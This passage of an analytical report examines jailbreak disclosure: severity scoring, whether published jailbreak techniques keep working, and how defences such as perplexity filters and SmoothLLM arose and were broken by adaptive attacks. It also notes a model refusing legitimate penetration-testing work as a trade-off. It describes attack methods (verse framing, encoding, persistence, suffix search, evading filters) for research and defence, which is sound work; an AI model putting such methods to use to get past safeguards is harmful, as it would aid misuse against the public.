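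L also grows as more people learn the secret. If 50 people know a method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, the probability of at least one leak is about 40%. A method can easily reach that many people. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing, and an industry scale would encourage companies to exchange findings. These are good ways to improve defences, but each makes it harder to justify setting L to zero. By the time Fable 5 returned, the press was describing the Amazon technique in some detail.

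A discoverability score also goes out of date. A secret method can spread across the internet within a day, with no change in what it does. In its Log4Shell example, Anthropic accepts that capability gain depends on the date of the assessment, and discoverability needs the same treatment. A provider that relied on an old rating could leave a jailbreak in the slow queue after attackers had found it.

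CNAS's diffusion axis is more finely graded. It runs from a single sophisticated team, through moderately capable groups that share methods, to an openly published technique and finally an openly published prompt. The last distinction is useful because a researcher who explains an idea but leaves out the working text gives attackers less help than someone who posts a prompt ready to copy. Under Anthropic's definition, a technique that is already public gets the full score, so a paper that withholds the prompt might score the same as a post that includes it.

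### What the score rewards

Anthropic says it will use the ratings to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks. For jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Jailbreaks with a low rating could therefore wait longer for a response. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a HackerOne programme for submissions about Fable 5.

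Suppose two researchers find the same jailbreak in different models, and one reports it only to the provider while the other posts it online. Under the draft, the privately reported jailbreak gets a lower score for discoverability and may take longer to fix, although the researcher who reported it behaved better. If frustrated by the delay, that researcher can raise the score by publishing. Slow software vendors once drove researchers to publish vulnerabilities on the Bugtraq mailing list in much the same way.

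The provider also has a bad incentive, because it can lower a jailbreak's rating without fixing anything, by persuading the finder to stay silent. A company that put every outside tester under a confidentiality agreement would record less severe jailbreaks than one that let them publish, even if the two models were equally weak. The rule that graders can raise a rating but not lower it helps only if they want to raise it, and a provider that grades itself has a motive to understate severity, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe.

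Still, a published scale helps people who find jailbreaks dispute a provider's severity rating. At present a provider can call a report minor without explaining why. Under a common scale, a researcher could ask for the score on each axis and challenge a particular one, for example by showing that no weaker model can do what the jailbroken one did. A government would also have to give its reasons in terms that outsiders could at least partly check.

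An independent grader would reduce the conflict of interest. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to run a standing process that takes in reports, reproduces each attack and its variants, tests them on other companies' models and assesses the severity. The tests on other models would address the question that Anthropic and the government could not settle in public. CNAS also wants the process to authorise public disclosure, but the NSA is a questionable choice for that role because an intelligence agency sometimes wants to keep flaws for its own use.

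A simpler improvement would be to give each jailbreak two severity ratings, one based on how secret it is now and one that assumes full publication. The provider could use the first to decide what to fix first, and the second to decide how thorough the fix must be and how much credit the finder deserves. A large gap between the ratings would show that the provider was relying on secrecy. The second rating would stay the same whether the finder published the jailbreak or signed a confidentiality agreement with the provider.

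## Whether published attacks stop working

If publishing an attack speeds up the fix, the attack should fail on models released afterwards. Whether it does depends on whether "the attack" means an exact prompt or the idea behind it.

### Prompts from public forums

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) assembled the first large collection of public jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now*. They gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly from users' labels. These came from 803 accounts, most of which posted only one, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Much of this happened on public Reddit forums, which OpenAI could also read.

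Shen and colleagues combined the jailbreaks with questions from 13 categories that OpenAI forbids. Five of the prompts worked about 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five still worked after more than 240 days online, though it may not have worked throughout that period.

In the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, about 71% of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. OpenAI had not announced a new safeguard, so Shen and colleagues inferred one from the results. Publicity may have led OpenAI to add it, although OpenAI could also have found the prompts in its own logs.

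After OpenAI's fix, the most effective jailbreaks still worked 47.7% of the time. Changing 5% of their words raised the rate to 77.8%, and changing 10% raised it to 85.7%. The average jailbreak in the collection was 555 tokens long, so an attacker could undo much of the fix by replacing a few dozen words.

### Sixty-seven known techniques

In July 2026 Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, published a much more systematic test, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories, social media and chat groups. They expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts, so they usually kept only the underlying mechanism and wrote a new prompt designed to work with any harmful request. Their results therefore show whether published ideas still work, but are little evidence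 of whether old prompts do when copied word for word.

The techniques fall into four groups:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story
- 21 augmentations, which support it, for example with a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations, which change its form, for example by encoding the text
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first answer

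Each attack used one core strategy with any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up. These rules allow more than 100 million combinations. Timm and colleagues tested 1,500 of them: they drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests with hardly any innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half were less technical but openly harmful.

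Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team tested the attacks in stages. An attack first had to work on four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24. The team ran the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of these counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among the expert's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random | Stricter estimate by domain, except biology |
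|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 | over $14,200 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and almost half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the expert hadn't tailored them to either model. No attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, so the stricter estimate for biology is over $14,200 for all four.

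The average cost is simply the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten successes may be minor variations on a single idea. The stricter estimate is the expected cost for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first reliable one:

cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × r

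Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the average chance that a candidate passes an initial eight-request screening. Candidates that pass then face a full test of 103 requests. N is the number of candidates, W is the number expected to pass both tests, and r raises the cost when the successful candidates are very similar.

By this measure even Gemini's cheapest domain costs $307, so the claim that it broke for under $300 depends on how the cost is calculated. The difference would hardly matter to a terrorist group. But all the figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone starting from nothing would have to build it first.

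FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result. It says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, but Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for biology on that model.

### What it means that two models held

No attack succeeded against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so W is close to zero and the formula gives no finite cost. Timm and colleagues replaced W with about 3, the largest expected number of successes that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none. The resulting minimum cost of $14,200 depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tested. If it had tested twice as many and still found none that worked, it would have reported a higher minimum for the same models.

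If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, about 300,000 of 100 million combinations would be working jailbreaks.

The attacks were also fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that repeatedly revise an attack in response to the model's replies, such as AISI's automated search. They acknowledge that such methods can work especially well on the best-defended models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. AISI's specialists found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model's clean record in FAR.AI's tests applies only to a set of known techniques. FAR.AI also tested chat exchanges rather than long tasks with tools, and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct.

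The biology results also need caution, because the automated grading may have missed some universal jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of it, they found it had missed 33% of successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successes on every attack, even a perfect biology jailbreak would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be that uniform, because ten attacks did pass in biology on an earlier model, Grok 4.3.

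None of this accounts for the gap between the providers. The same 1,500 attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks on two models and none on the other two. The ranking stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions behind their cost estimates.

FAR.AI turned the test into a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires providers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with the listed weapons or cyberattacks. The standard requires only defences that several leading developers have publicly described and already use, so a model that fails has a weakness that other companies have shown how to reduce. Models can meet the standard and still be vulnerable to other attacks.

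The team also tested earlier models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's success was not confined to their newest releases. xAI's newer model did better only in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. A known attack can therefore keep working after the same company releases a new model.

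### Requests written as verse

A published technique can be a general idea, such as writing a harmful request as a poem. For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 harmful requests as poems and sent each one once to 25 models. On average, 62% of the answers were unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, and GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to two.

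To check that the result didn't depend on their skill as poets, they had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. This table gives the percentage of unsafe answers by provider.

| Provider | Plain prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% |
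| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

A model's provider predicted its weakness better than its size or ability did. Among models from the same company, though, smaller ones often refused more. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, gave no unsafe answers to the 20 poems. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a poem is asking for, so a low rate of unsafe answers is not always the result of a better safeguard.

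The Indian Express's figure of 31 systems for the poetry attack probably comes from a later study by the same laboratory. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models with five other styles, including imitations of theological debate and bureaucratic language. The models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the plain requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, at 16.7%, while OpenAI's rate was around 42%.

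By then the verse study had been public for about five months. Galisai and colleagues did not test the poems again, so providers may have fixed the weakness to that style. If OpenAI changed its safeguards in response to the verse study, the changes did not protect very well against the new styles. The two studies used different models and methods, so the rise from 8.7% to 42% does not mean that OpenAI's safeguards got worse.

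Both studies also covered milder harms, such as defamation, and counted an answer as unsafe more readily than FAR.AI did. These differences probably partly explain why OpenAI and Anthropic did worse in the studies than on the leaderboard.

The Indian Express quotes Anthropic spokesperson Paruul Maheshwary as saying that Claude's protections have many layers and that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." The low attack success rates against Anthropic's models in both studies partly support this, but at a rate of 16.7%, an attacker still gets an answer to about one request in six on the first try.

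### Newer models

FAR.AI promised to update its leaderboard as companies released new models, but its published July results cover products that companies were already replacing. By December, other testers were reporting on Gemini 4, Grok 4.7, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

A rival ranking from F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, suggests that xAI has improved. In July, F5 Labs (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 a security score of 93.08 and Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25. In August, it ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, which matches FAR.AI's order. But a later edition of its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, with a score of 93.31.

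The bad publicity in July may have pushed xAI to act, or the company may already have been working on better safeguards. A change of settings could also account for some of the gain. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that turning on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks spread over several messages by almost 45 percentage points. The Grok 4.7 entry on F5's board is labelled "High", presumably for its reasoning setting.

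Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December (Gray Swan, 2026). The tracker publishes results from 17 tests and builds on attacks collected in public challenges with more than 23,000 participants. Gray Swan funds these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, though it also does private testing for AI companies.

The test most relevant to known attacks covers prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document or web page that a model reads for its user. According to iAfrica, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant, with attackers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. At the other end, Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time, although Nvidia had helped to develop 12 of the tracker's tests.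 Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a failure rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Similarly, in Cisco's tests, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time with a single message and 11.16% over several. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. Persistence is one of the oldest jailbreak techniques, and it still sometimes works even on the better-defended models.

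### Why providers with the same knowledge differ

Public knowledge of an attack isn't always enough to produce a fix. Google and xAI could read the same papers and forums as Anthropic and OpenAI, yet the four companies had different results against FAR.AI's 67 techniques. Knowledge inside a company isn't always enough either. The Next Web reports that by 2024 OpenAI's own tests had shown that extended questioning could draw increasingly dangerous biological advice from ChatGPT, but Timm and colleagues date OpenAI's layered defences to July 2025.

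They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on such layers. This fits the order of events, since Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, two months before OpenAI's system. Safeguards can also improve quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

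The companies don't publish what they spend on safeguards, so outsiders can't compare their budgets. Google has far more money than Anthropic, so a shortage of funds is unlikely to explain Gemini's results. Anthropic and OpenAI may have started earlier or assigned more people to the problem. They also seem more open to outside scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits OpenAI with strong external testing and Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, though such scrutiny is only loosely connected to stopping known jailbreaks.

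Another possible explanation is that some companies are less willing to block honest customers. One case gives direct evidence of this trade-off. LayerX told Anthropic that claiming to be testing a network's defences could get Claude to attack the network. The Indian Express reported that the loophole was still open weeks later, and that closing it might have stopped companies from testing their own systems. Anthropic later chose to block penetration testing in Fable 5. It knew about the loophole in both cases, but with Fable 5 it was willing to refuse more legitimate work.

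FAR.AI's leaderboard can't show how much this matters when comparing companies, because Timm and colleagues scored the models only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have come first. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this problem by pairing each harmful request with a harmless one and reporting mistakes on both. Without similar figures for the four models on the leaderboard, it is impossible to tell how much of Fable 5's and GPT-5.6 Sol's advantage came from refusing harmless requests too.

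Fear of blocking customers is a more convincing explanation for weak safeguards against cyberattacks than against chemical weapons. Security professionals make many requests that look like attacks, while very few people have an honest reason to ask for help with a nerve agent. Cunningham and colleagues' system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, so a provider can guard against weapons requests without refusing many ordinary ones. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 had universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons and explosives as well as for cyberattacks.

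The differences within a single company point more towards priorities. xAI eliminated the universal biology jailbreaks that FAR.AI's expert had found in Grok 4.3 but left similar weaknesses in the other domains. This could be luck, since there were few biology jailbreaks, but xAI appears to have worked on biology before the other domains.

Google's results vary in a similar way. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly against known jailbreaks, while Gemini 4 did better than any other model against prompt injection. Google has a stronger commercial reason to stop prompt injection than jailbreaks, because the victim is often a customer, such as a company whose files leak through an AI assistant, and can cancel its contract. People harmed by a jailbroken model usually have no contract with the provider. But Gemini 4 is also newer, and Google may have strengthened its defences against jailbreaks too. Running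 FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Gemini 4 would help show which explanation is right.

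## What published attacks did for defensive research

A published attack also reaches researchers outside the companies, who can build defences for any provider to use. This happened with one attack from July 2023, which later papers name as the attack their defences were meant to stop.

### An automated attack

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 27 July 2023) described a program that searches for short strings of odd text. Adding one of these strings to a harmful request makes the model much more likely to answer. Until then, people had written most jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had largely failed on models trained to refuse.

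The search needs gradients, so the team ran it on open-weight models, mainly Vicuna. They then tried the strings on commercial models, using 388 harmful requests. In the last column, an attack counts as successful if at least one of the strings worked.

| Model | Request alone | With the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |
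| Claude 1 (Anthropic) | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0% | 2.1% |

Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did badly partly because Vicuna's developers trained their model on ChatGPT's answers, which makes the two models alike. A filter in Claude 2's chat interface may have helped protect it.

The team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing, and expected the examples in the paper to stop working. They argued that the techniques were simple and had appeared in similar forms before, so any dedicated team would eventually find the attack. Handwritten jailbreaks were already widespread, so publishing did little extra harm for now. They also hoped that other researchers would work on the problem.

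The claim that anyone would have found the attack is uncertain. Two team members, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, had reported earlier that existing automated searches could not reliably break such models, so experts could evidently miss the attack. But Zou and colleagues also point out that models worth attacking in this way had only recently appeared. More people would probably have started looking soon.

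### Defences built for one attack

The strings had an obvious weakness, which is that they did not look much like language. A model can measure this as perplexity, which is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A filter can block any prompt whose perplexity is above a chosen limit. An attacker could try to hide a string in a longer text. For example, 80 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by 20 strange ones with a perplexity of 5,000, have an overall perplexity of only about 60. A better filter therefore checks the text in short windows, so that the strange part stands out.

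Gabriel Alon and Michael Kamfonas proposed a perplexity filter in August 2023, the month after the July attack. In September, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested several defences against the same attack. At most 1% of the attack prompts got past its basic perplexity filter on any of five models, and none got past a version that checked each prompt one window of text at a time.

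The basic filter also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, and the windowed version flagged about 9%. Jain and colleagues thought refusing so many would be untenable, and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead.

Jain and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and changed the search to favour more natural text. The search struggled to find strings that were both natural and effective. When it favoured natural text as strongly as it could while remaining useful, only 20% of its prompts got past the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues limited their claim to the search methods then available. About 13 months later, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) reported an adapted search that beat this kind of filter on a model with strong safety training. Its authors believed this search was the first to do so.

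*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) appeared on 5 October, ten weeks after the attack. It showed that randomly changing about a tenth of the characters in an attack string could bring the attack's success rate below 1%. Its defence makes several copies of each prompt, changes random characters in every copy and collects the model's answers. It then takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful, and returns one that agrees with the majority.

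Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of defeating the attack. With N copies, the defence works with probability

P = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With five copies and α at 0.8, P is about 94%. With α at 0.4, it is about 32%, which is worse than using a single copy. The defence therefore depends on the attack being fragile. Most models can read an English sentence with a few typos, so α is likely to be low for a jailbreak written in plain English.

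*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared these defences on Vicuna the following spring. It reused prompts that had worked on the undefended model and did not adapt them.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings from the July 2023 method | 80% | 3% | 4% |
| Readable prompts that another model wrote and revised | 69% | 69% | 55% |
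| A popular handwritten prompt | 90% | 90% | 73% |
| A handwritten template with a searched string | 89% | 88% | 68% |

Both defences nearly eliminated the attack that had inspired them, but the perplexity filter did almost nothing against the others. All four designers of SmoothLLM were on the team, so they were reporting the limits of their own work. The SmoothLLM paper had claimed that a searched-string attack from the same family as the one in the last row almost never succeeded against the defence. The two tests used different requests, and probably different settings, but their results differ widely.

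Later work found the same pattern. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaced random character changes with changes that keep a prompt's meaning, to try to cover more kinds of jailbreak. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter works extremely well against gibberish injections but badly against readable ones.

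### Shared tests

By early 2024 researchers had published many attacks, but nobody could say which was strongest. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found that earlier papers had used at least nine different ways of testing. One neglected setting, the maximum length of the model's answer, could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench was released in February 2024, about six months after the attack. It provided common rules and 510 harmful requests for testing attacks and defences. Mazeika and colleagues used it to compare 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They found that every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though none of the attacks worked well on all the models.

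Mazeika and colleagues also built a defence from the July 2023 attack by running it against a model throughout training, so that the attack strings kept changing as the model improved. The attack succeeded 5.9% of the time on the trained model, compared with about 30% on Meta's Llama 2 models, which had been the most resistant until then. The defence helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training. They suggested that developers would need to train against several different attacks.

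JailbreakBench followed about two months after HarmBench. Its archive contains the jailbreak prompts and the models' answers, because Chao and colleagues had found that withheld prompts and private code made much of the earlier work impossible to reproduce. They sent the material to leading AI companies before releasing it. Within two months other researchers were using it, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5.

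The benchmarks also made it easier to catch exaggerated success rates. Many early papers used a grader that looked for refusal phrases and counted any other answer as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six graders with human judgements on 300 examples. The phrase-matching grader agreed with people only 56% of the time and counted 64% of failed attacks as successes. If an attack actually worked on 20% of requests, that grader would give a success rate of about 70%. The best grader, a version of Meta's Llama 3, would give about 28%. The examples included harmless ones chosen to look suspicious, so the error rates on an ordinary test might be lower.

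Souly and colleagues (2024) built StrongREJECT, a benchmark that grades how useful a harmful answer is as well as whether the model refused. They found that many published jailbreaks worked less well than their inventors had claimed. Some got the model to answer but made the answers worse. A provider that trusted the published figures could waste time defending against an attack that gave criminals nothing useful.

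The July 2023 attack looked weaker when other researchers repeated it. When Zou and colleagues searched for a separate string for each request, they reported success on 56% of requests to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. Mazeika and colleagues measured about 32%, and Chao and colleagues measured 3%. Chao and colleagues attribute their lower figures mainly to harder requests and a stricter grader. They could run this check because Zou and colleagues had published their code, whereas an exaggerated claim about a secret attack could go uncorrected for much longer.

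### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

By 2025 researchers had proposed many more defences. One of the best known was circuit breakers, a training method published in 2024 and meant to interrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. Three of the six people behind the July 2023 attack helped develop the method.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers, a little over two years after the original attack. The original papers for most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack that seemed most likely to beat it. The several kinds they used included automated searches that used the result of each attempt to revise the next. The attacks broke all 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the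 time against most of them.

| Defence | How it works | Aimed at | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction optimised against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 96–98% |
| Circuit breakers | Trains the model | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Make the user's real task clearer | Prompt injection | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | Prompt injection | 96% |
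| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Check text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | over 90% |
| PIGuard | Checks text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | Prompt injection | 76–95% |

MetaSecAlign's original test reported a 2% attack success rate, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96% in the same kind of setting. StruQ and Data Sentinel, which also concern prompt injection, failed in every case tested, though their tests measure success differently.

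A competition with $20,000 in prizes also drew more than 500 participants, who together beat every challenge. On a smaller set of tasks given to both, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded on every task.

Tests of MELON provide a rare measurement of how much secrecy adds to a defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction that attackers are not supposed to know about. An automated search without any information about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time by trial and error. When Nasr and colleagues gave the search the full details of MELON's design, its success rate rose to 95%, so secrecy had lowered the rate by 19 percentage points.

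These results reflect badly on the published defences, but they apply less directly to a hosted model. Only two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues evaluated each defence separately, let some of the attack searches use a classifier's confidence score, and deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A provider can hide the score, combine several defences and ban an account that keeps probing. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which use several of these measures, took far more effort to break.

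Researchers disagree about whether a defence has failed if breaking it takes a lot of computing power. Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computing power an attacker needs, and that developers should usually assume an attacker cannot see its key parts. Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the design, and don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. Jain and colleagues' standard suits a provider choosing what to install now, but Nasr and colleagues' is better for judging a scientific claim that a method works, since other people may use the method without the provider's rate limits or account checks.

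### How defences become fitted to known attacks

Researchers designing a defence need examples of attacks, and published ones are the easiest to get. They train or adjust the defence until it blocks those attacks, then test it on the same attacks or close variants. A low attack success rate in that test may mean only that the defence works against those attacks. Athalye and colleagues found similarly weak testing of defences for image classifiers in 2018, and Carlini worked on both that study and the 2025 study.

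Benchmarks can encourage researchers to fit defences to known attacks if they treat a good score as the goal. Mazeika and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving 410 of HarmBench's 510 requests for the final test and forbidding researchers to tune their methods on them. Researchers can still tune a defence to the attack methods, which are the same for both sets of requests. Chao and colleagues addressed the problem more directly by encouraging people to submit new attacks and to design them for particular defences. They also warned that their results from reused prompts were only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

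Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. They recommend that researchers try to break their own defences by hand and publish them in a form that others can easily attack.

A defence fitted to known attacks still has some use, because many attackers copy what they find online. FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that some leading models could not stop even known techniques in 2026. Nasr and colleagues accept that classifiers can block unsophisticated attackers, but warn developers not to rely on them alone. It is a mistake to report protection against copied attacks as protection against attackers in general.

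Publication contributed to the false confidence by supplying the fixed sets of attacks, but it also made the correction possible. Nasr and colleagues could break the 12 defences partly because the designers had published enough detail for others to rebuild or run them. HarmBench, which had introduced its own defence in 2024, supplied the requests used to test RPO and circuit breakers. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still recommends HarmBench for developing attacks and defences together.

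The defences that followed the July 2023 attack were mostly disappointing as finished products. But researchers learned which weaknesses those defences shared and how to test for them, and this is probably a better argument for having published the attack than the defences themselves.

### How much to publish

Researchers can publish part of an attack, and each choice leaves other people able to do different things.

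| What the finder releases | What others can do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Code and working prompts | Repeat the test, train defences, or misuse the prompts immediately | Repeating it on a hosted model that has since changed |
| Code without the full prompts | Produce new prompts, given enough computing power | Checking the original prompts |
| A description of the method | Build their own version | Knowing whether a failure comes from the method or their version of it |
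| Prompts on request | Repeat the test, if the finder approves them | Getting access as an unknown researcher |

Zou and colleagues released their code but avoided printing complete prompts. This made copying slightly harder for people without technical skills, but barely hindered anyone with a suitable processor. Mazeika and colleagues needed about 20 minutes on one high-end graphics processor to compute an attack string for one request to a small model. The code Zou and colleagues released can also produce strings that work on many requests and several models, though these take longer.

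Releasing a few prompts from an automated attack without its code would help a provider block those prompts, but the provider would have to devise variants itself. Outside researchers could not test whether a defence stops new strings generated by the same method. The code is therefore more useful to both attackers and defenders than any single prompt.

Shah and colleagues (2023) described a way to get a model to take on a persona that would answer harmful requests, but did not release their prompts. An experienced reader could try the general idea, but would have to work out the details without knowing how close the result was to the original. If the new version failed, the reader could not tell whether the provider had fixed the weakness, Shah and colleagues had exaggerated it, or the new prompts were worse.

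Mazeika and colleagues list the persona attack in their survey of earlier attacks but did not test it in HarmBench. They give no reason, and they also left out at least one other published attack, so the persona attack's missing prompts may not be why. Its inventors had not compared it with any other method, and including it in HarmBench would have shown how strong it was.

Giving prompts to approved researchers would solve part of this problem, because they could test defences against the real attack without making it available to casual attackers. But the finder would have to check each applicant, answer requests for years and trust everyone who received a copy. A researcher at a well-known university would probably get access more easily than an independent one, even if the independent researcher had the better defence. An archive run by an institution would at least remain available if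 the finder changed jobs.

Chao and colleagues released everything because most attack code was already public, much of the information in the answers was available through search engines, and developers could train models on the prompts. Those reasons suited requests and models from 2024, but they would be much weaker for a working prompt that got a current model to help with a biological weapon.

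A provider can change a hosted model without notice, so even complete publication of an attack may not let others repeat the result. If the finder waits to publish until the provider has blocked the attack, outsiders may never be able to confirm that it worked. Open-weight models stay the same, which helps explain why so much of this research uses old ones such as Vicuna and Llama 2, although they lack the layers of protection that commercial providers have since added.

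### What would have happened without publication

Publication clearly caused some of this research. Jain et al. and Robey et al. built their experiments around the July 2023 attack, which they could not have done without learning of it. It is much harder to show that publication also made commercial models safer, because nobody can observe what would have happened over the same years without it.

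Some companies didn't need the paper to learn about the attack. Carlini and Nasr worked at Google DeepMind, so people at Google knew about it from the start, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic heard about it before publication. Claude 2 already resisted the attack strings. If later models also resisted them, ordinary improvements in training might be the reason.

The early evidence on OpenAI's models is mixed. Chao and colleagues computed new strings on Vicuna and tried them on later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using a stricter grader than the original paper. The new strings succeeded on 47% of requests to a GPT-3.5 version from November 2023, more than three months after the original paper was published. That paper's best short string had also succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5, so given the stricter grader, the newer version looks no better protected and may have been worse. On GPT-4,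 the success rate fell from about 35% for the original paper's best short string to 4% for the new strings on a version from January 2024. OpenAI may have improved GPT-4 in response to the attack, but the harder test also accounts for some of the fall.

Providers' records would be better evidence. A company could disclose when its staff first learned of an attack, when they began work on a defence and when they deployed it. Publication probably added little if work usually started soon after the private report, but probably mattered if work started only after the press wrote about the attack. OpenAI's filter for the training-data attack fits the second pattern, since it appeared around the date of publication, almost three months after the researchers' private report. But OpenAI could have been preparing it all along.

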